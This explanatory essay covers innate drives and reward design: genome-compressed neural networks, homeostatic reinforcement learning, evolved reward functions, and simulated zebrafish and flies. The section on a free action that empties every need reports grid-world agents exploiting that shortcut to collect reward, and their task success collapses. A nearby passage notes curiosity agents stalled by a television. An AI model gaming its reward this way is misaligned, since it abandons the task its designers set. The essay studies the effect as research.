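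Shuvaev and colleagues tested how much ability such rules can encode. They gave every unit in an artificial network a short binary label, and trained a much smaller network, standing in for the genome, to calculate the connection strength between any two units from their labels. They trained the large network on a task for a while, trained the small one to reproduce its connections, rebuilt the large one from the small one's output, and repeated this hundreds of times.

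In the test on handwritten digits, the large network had 636,010 adjustable numbers and the small one had 1,973. A large network built entirely from the small one recognised 94% of digits before any training of its own, compared with 98% for a fully trained network and 10% for guessing. Shuffling its connections reduced its accuracy to the level of guessing. On a harder set of colour photographs, a network compressed 92-fold got 76% right before training, compared with 89% after full training.

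The inherited knowledge didn't always help with new tasks. Networks that started out able to read digits learned to recognise clothes slightly more slowly than untrained ones, as if they first had to unlearn the digits. Compressed knowledge from the photographs did help with reading house numbers, particularly in the first two layers, but the last two layers slowed learning. The method also passes on what each generation has learned, which real genomes don't do. Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, but expect natural selection to have a similar overall effect.

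These networks could identify a handwritten seven without having learned to, so a small genome can provide a detector for something fairly complicated. The unit for "seven" was in the same place every time because the designers had fixed what each output meant. Animals could inherit similar detectors for things that change little over thousands of generations, such as faces or snakes. The genome is too small to list the cortex's connections one by one, but it has plenty of room for particular circuits. Recording whether each of 1,000 neurons connects to each of the others would take about a million bits, less than a thousandth of the human genome.

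The genome can't point to the salt lever because there is no particular neuron to pick out until the rat has learned about the lever. A larger genome wouldn't help, since any genome already has room for the roughly 33 bits needed to pick out one neuron among 10 billion.

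## Simulated agents with built-in drives

The designers of an artificial agent choose what it has before it starts learning, so they can test whether a proposed innate mechanism would be enough to produce a behaviour. It is harder to establish whether an animal inherits the same mechanism, because very different programs can produce similar behaviour.

### Reward as a return to balance

A planning rat needs a value for salt that depends on its need state. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, calculate that value from the state of the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or sodium, has a current level h and a set point h*. The body's overall deviation is

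D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + ...)^(1/k)

with one term for each quantity. The reward for eating or drinking something is the deviation before it minus the deviation after it.

In an example with sodium as the only variable, n and k are both 1, the set point is 10, and a mouthful of salt adds 3. At a level of 6, the mouthful reduces the deviation from 4 to 1, so the reward is +3. At a level of 10, it increases the deviation from 0 to 3, so the reward is −3. At a level of 8, it overshoots the set point to 11, reducing the deviation only from 2 to 1, so the reward is +1.

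Larger exponents reproduce two more features of real appetites. If n is 4 and k is 2, the mouthful is worth 15 at a salt level of 6 and 33 at a level of 3, so salt is more rewarding to a rat that needs it more. If the rat at level 6 is also 5 units short of water, the same mouthful is worth only 4.7. Needs compete like this in animals, where calcium deprivation, for example, reduces the appetite for phosphorus.

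Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to keeping the body near the set point, provided the agent discounts later rewards. For example, suppose two routes lead from a deviation of 4 to a deviation of 0, one through 1 and the other through 10. Without discounting, both earn 4 in total, and the agent has no reason to avoid the more dangerous second route. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first earns 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 3.9 and the second −6 + 0.9 × 10 = 3.

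The same reward can teach an agent to act before a need arises. In an experiment published in 1980, a cue preceded each injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to counteract the cooling, and when the cue appeared without alcohol on the ninth day, their temperature rose above normal. Simulated agents also learned to warm up early, because doing so reduced the deviation that followed. Keramati and Gutkin point out that the κ model can't explain this early response, since the body has no need yet when the cue appears.

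### Taste as an advance estimate

Food and water take time to reach the blood, but animals find them rewarding at once. Keramati and Gutkin therefore base the reward on how taste and smell predict the food or water will affect the body, while the body's state changes by the actual effect. This estimate plays a similar role to a Thought Assessor's forecast, and it may be learned or evolved.

A simulation tested the idea against an older experiment in which thirsty animals pecked a key for water. When the water went into the mouth, the animals pecked faster at first and then slowed down as their thirst faded. When it went straight into the stomach through a tube, they never took up pecking, although the water relieved their thirst just as well. The simulated agents did the same, because water in the stomach has no taste and so earns no reward. When an agent got half its water by mouth and half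 by tube, it stopped at the same total but took longer to reach it.

A drive that relies on taste can go wrong when taste is a poor guide to nutrition. Saccharin is rewarding although it contains no energy, which fits the model if sweetness makes the brain overestimate the energy it is getting. For very tasty food, Keramati and Gutkin add a fixed bonus, T, to the reward for each mouthful. If the deviation from the set point is squared, the bonus has the same effect as raising the set point by T/(2K), where K is the amount each mouthful adds. With T = 12 and K = 3, an agent with a set point of 10 would eat as if its set point were 12.

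The bonus does not easily explain why Rowland's depleted rats drank about twice as much concentrated salt solution as they needed. The formula predicts a larger excess when each mouthful contains less salt, but the rats' intake came much closer to their deficit with the dilute solution. To fit these results, the strong solution would need a much larger bonus, which is hard to reconcile with depleted rats' preference for moderate saltiness.

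Taste also matters in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation*, which applies the theory to sodium. Mice that lacked sodium drank less salt solution if they tasted salt throughout the test, regardless of what they did, and so did the simulated mice. The simulated mice drank less because the constant taste rewarded doing nothing almost as much as drinking. In real mice, the taste of salt directly reduces the activity of cells that signal the need for sodium, so although the model matched the amount they drank, it may have the wrong mechanism.

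### A need the agent has never had

The reward formula gives salt the right value during a first shortage, but an agent that learns only from rewards has to taste the salt to learn that value. The simulated mice in *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* had one stored value for drinking salt water and another for doing nothing, both starting at 0. Their sodium level was 0 and their set point was 50. They chose at random at first and needed about 20 trials before they drank almost every time. The paper acknowledges that its model can't switch preferences immediately and may need another mechanism.

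One possible mechanism is based on brainstem cells that seem to hold back salt drinking all the time. Silencing them makes mice drink more salt solution, and the simulation reproduces this by removing a fixed penalty on that action. If a lack of sodium lifted the penalty, the change would be immediate. However, the penalty applies to drinking salt water, an action the programmers supplied, so lifting it wouldn't send a rat to one lever rather than another.

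Separate stored values for each bodily state don't help either, since Keramati and Gutkin's agent has to experience a state to learn which actions are good in it. (This raises the worry that an animal would have to nearly die to learn that extreme states are bad. In their simulations it didn't. An agent that wanders at random usually turns back before going far, and each punished step makes it less likely to go that way again. Among 100,000 agents that started 30 units from the set point, none went further than 61 units away.)

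They also describe a version that plans, but they did not test it on a need the agent had never felt before. This agent learns which taste follows which action, then calculates the reward from the predicted taste and its current bodily state. A rat that worked this way and had learned about the salt lever would expect a reward of −3 from it at a sodium level of 10. If its sodium level fell to 6, it would expect +3 and approach the lever without tasting anything first.

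The planning version might not need an inherited link between sodium and its taste. Salt raises the body's sodium even when the body has plenty, so a rat could learn the size of the effect then. It would have to inherit only the set point and a way to sense its sodium level.

The same reasoning fails for water. A young rat that has drunk when it had enough water should have learned what water does to its body, and should look for water the first time it is dehydrated, but Hall's young rats didn't. Dickinson's thirsty rats also had to drink sugar water while thirsty before they worked harder for it. So the planning version can explain the salt lever only if it also predicts more flexibility than rats show with water and sugar water. It would fit better if rats were born with an estimate for the taste of sodium and had to learn the others, but then the link between sodium and its taste would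 be inherited after all.

Keramati and Gutkin's theory also applies only to quantities that the body regulates. They leave open how to extend it to social rewards or novelty, so it does not yet explain why a chick finds the sight of a hen rewarding.

### Drives found by search

Someone still has to choose the set points. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto proposed letting simulated evolution choose the whole reward function instead. Their method separates fitness, which measures how well an agent does by the designer's standard, from reward, which the agent learns from. The search tries many reward functions, lets agents learn from each one, and keeps those that lead to the highest fitness. The winning function may reward things that aren't directly connected to fitness, such as seeing something new, if they help the agent learn. They concluded that rewards for curiosity and rewards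 for food differ only in degree.

Metoyer (2026), in *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, used such a search to find drives for agents in small grid worlds with keys and locked doors. Each agent had four needs, which four kinds of event could relieve: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping something, and opening or closing a door or opening a box. The level of each need, h, starts every episode at 0.5 and stays between 0 and 1. The total drive is the sum of wh² over the four needs, where w is each need's weight. The agent's reward is the reduction in total drive, a version of Keramati and Gutkin's reward. The search set each need's weight, how much one event relieves the need and how fast the need grows back.

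An evolutionary algorithm tested 120 sets of these numbers in 12 generations of ten, drawing each generation mostly from the region where earlier ones had done well. For comparison, Metoyer tested another 120 sets drawn at random. Fitness was the agents' average success rate over the whole of training on two tasks. Metoyer then trained 20 new agents with the best reward from each search, on those two tasks and on a third that neither search had used:

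| What the agents learned from | Door and key | Unlock and pick up | New task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward only | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| Task reward and a bonus for novelty | 0.60 | 0.006 | 0.06 |
| Task reward and evolved drives | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Task reward and best random drives | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Task reward and hand-designed drives | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.77 |

The evolved drives helped a great deal, even on the new task. They reward an agent for the first thing it picks up, the first thing it drops and the first door it opens in each episode. Only the need for new views returns after it is satisfied. None of the drives is specific to keys or goals, but an agent that picks things up and opens doors is more likely to find the solution by chance.

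The hand-designed drives did best on the new task because their designer had made them count only what mattered there, which was picking up a key and opening the locked door. On the "unlock and pick up" task, where they counted any object and any door, they did much worse than the evolved drives.

But evolution did little better than random search. The rewards they found were about equally good on the training tasks, and the evolved one did better only on the new task. Metoyer suspects that only four yes-or-no choices mattered, namely whether the weights on picking up and on opening were positive, and whether each of those needs came back after being relieved. If so, about 1 in 16 random sets, or seven or eight of the 120, would get all four right. Good drives were common because Metoyer had already chosen four useful events. Natural selection also has to find the detectors for such events,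 and this experiment doesn't show how hard that is.

### A free action that emptied every need

Metoyer then trained agents with the evolved drives on the door-and-key task again, but gave them an extra action that set all four needs to zero. The action carried no penalty and did not advance the task. The weights add up to about 2.56, so with every need at 0.5 the total drive is 2.56 × 0.25 = 0.64. An agent could collect all 0.64 by using the action once at the start.

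The average success rate fell from 0.83 to 0.14, below the 0.29 of agents that had no drives. The agents' reward from the drives rose only from 0.59 to 0.64 per episode. They could have earned both rewards by resetting their needs once and then solving the task, but only 4 of the 20 learned to solve it reliably, compared with all 20 when they had no reset action.

Late in training, the agents pressed the button on about 8% of steps, less often than if they had chosen among their seven actions at random, so they weren't pressing it obsessively either. More likely, a reset removes the rewards that the drives provide for learning. Once the need to pick something up is at zero and can't grow back, picking up the key no longer earns a reward from that drive, and the agent loses the guidance that had led it to the door. That would explain why the drives stopped helping, but not why agents with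 drives did worse than agents without them.

The search couldn't have prevented this, because the action didn't exist during the search. Metoyer recommends including any foreseeable shortcuts in the worlds used for the search. Natural selection has the same limitation. Lorenz's goslings, which followed his boots, are an example.

### A zebrafish with a frozen model of swimming

Curiosity is a built-in drive that agents can also satisfy too easily. Metoyer mentions an experiment by Burda and colleagues in which an agent earned reward whenever its predictions failed. When the researchers gave the agent a television and let it change the channel, its learning slowed drastically. *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents* (Keller, Tornell and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to avoid this by giving a simulated fish a fixed expectation of what swimming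 should do.

The simulation was meant to reproduce an experiment by Mu and colleagues on real zebrafish larvae. A larva with its head held in place sees stripes that move as if a current were carrying it backwards. Normally, the stripes respond when the larva swims against the current. When the experimenters stop the stripes from responding, the larva struggles for a while, gives up, and later tries again. Mu and colleagues found that certain neurons signal each failed attempt, and that star-shaped support cells called astrocytes add up these signals and eventually trigger other neurons that stop the swimming. When they interfered with the astrocytes, the larvae no longer gave up reliably.

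The simulated fish has a body with five joints and learns in two stages. In the first, it swims freely towards a target and rests when it gets there. Meanwhile it learns a world model that predicts what it will sense after each movement. Keller and colleagues then freeze this model, hold the fish's head in place and let it learn a second model of its new surroundings. The two models disagree about what swimming will do, and the size of the disagreement is the mismatch, e. The reward is

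r = |average of recent e − e|

minus a small penalty for effort. Suppose that e is 1 when the fish swims and 0 when it rests. If it has been resting, the average is near 0, and starting to swim earns a reward of nearly 1. As it keeps swimming, the average rises towards 1 and the reward fades. Resting then becomes the rewarding choice, until that fades too. Because the frozen model never changes, the reward for switching doesn't wear off as the fish learns more about its surroundings.

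After about 10 million steps of training, the simulated fish alternated steadily between swimming and resting, much as real larvae do. Simulated fish with four other kinds of curiosity became either always active or always passive. Keller and colleagues matched each recorded cell in the real fish's brain with the unit in the artificial network that had the most similar activity around the switches between swimming and resting. These matches captured nearly all of the activity that was consistent from fish to fish, and did better than matches to an untrained network, random noise or a simple controller based on Mu's findings.

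The behavioural match is less surprising than it looks, because the simulated fish is rewarded for changing what it does. Mu and colleagues had already found that the astrocytes keep a running average of failure, and Keller and colleagues point out that their own formula does the same. A network that learns to predict this reward must track the mismatch and its average, so some of its units will probably resemble the neurons and the astrocytes. The result shows that a drive of this form is sufficient to produce the behaviour, and it suggests a possible purpose for the recorded cell activity. Mu's interference with the astrocytes is much stronger evidence that real fish use such a mechanism.

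The results also don't show that the expectation is inherited. The simulated fish learned it from a reward that its designers had shaped so that it would experience both swimming and resting. A real larva may have learned it too, since it swims freely before anyone holds its head in place. An experimenter could test this by raising larvae from hatching in an arena where swimming never moves the scenery. If they still gave up and tried again, they would probably have inherited the expectation. If larvae learn it from swimming, these larvae should have no expectation to violate. A useful control for the simulation would be to freeze an untrained model, or one trained somewhere unlike a stream, and see whether the fish still alternates between trying and giving up.

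### Twenty drives in a simulated fly

Some of the same researchers then compared built-in drives in simulated fruit flies. In *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026) trained the flies with 20 different drives and no other reward. They didn't include the zebrafish drive, and none of the flies had a fixed model of the world. The researchers built in the drive, a realistic body and seven ready-made movements: walking forward, two kinds of turn to each side, stopping and grooming. The flies learned when to use each movement.

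Kutscher and colleagues compared their simulated flies with nine real flies that Brezovec and colleagues had recorded walking on a floating ball in the dark. Activity in one region of a real fly's brain predicted whether it would turn left or right 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues put their simulated flies on a virtual ball and tried to predict turns from the activity of the artificial networks. Nine of the 20 drives failed immediately because the flies with those drives never turned or turned only one way.

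A drive called DIAYN, short for "Diversity is All You Need", matched the real flies best. At the start of each training episode, the fly receives one of 50 arbitrary labels. A second network tries to guess the label from what the fly senses, and the fly earns

r = log q + log 50

where q is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A pure guess has q = 1/50 and earns 0, while q = 0.5 earns about 3.2. The fly therefore learns to behave differently for each label, so that the network can tell them apart.

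| | Turns predicted from internal activity | Turns predicted from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up, a curiosity drive | 65.4% | 66.3% |

Guessing would give 50%. DIAYN's simulated flies were more predictable than real flies, but in both, internal activity was about 1.1 times as informative as movement. Simulated flies with different labels also varied in how strongly they favoured left or right, as the real flies did. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that evolution may spread different habits of exploration across a population, so that each fly needs only one.

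This idea is interesting, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers trained each drive only once, so another run might have ranked them differently. Each simulated fly also kept the same label for all 30 minutes on the ball. If one label means "mostly turn left", a network that represents the label will predict left turns seconds ahead, even if it has not selected any of those turns in advance. Something similar could be true of the real flies, one of which turned left 140 times and right twice. Brezovec and colleagues attribute part of such imbalances to small differences in how they mounted each fly on the ball, which are unrelated to exploration.

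A drive that resembles an animal's may not be the best one for learning about the world. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) let agents explore with 24 different drives, then tested whether the learned world models were useful for new tasks. Each drive affected the world model only by changing where the agent went and what it saw, as a chick's preference for hens does. Curiosity drives did best overall. In a simple video game about gathering materials and making tools, the best of them reached 51% of the score of agents trained on the game itself. Many of the drives in DIAYN's family did no better in that game than random exploration.
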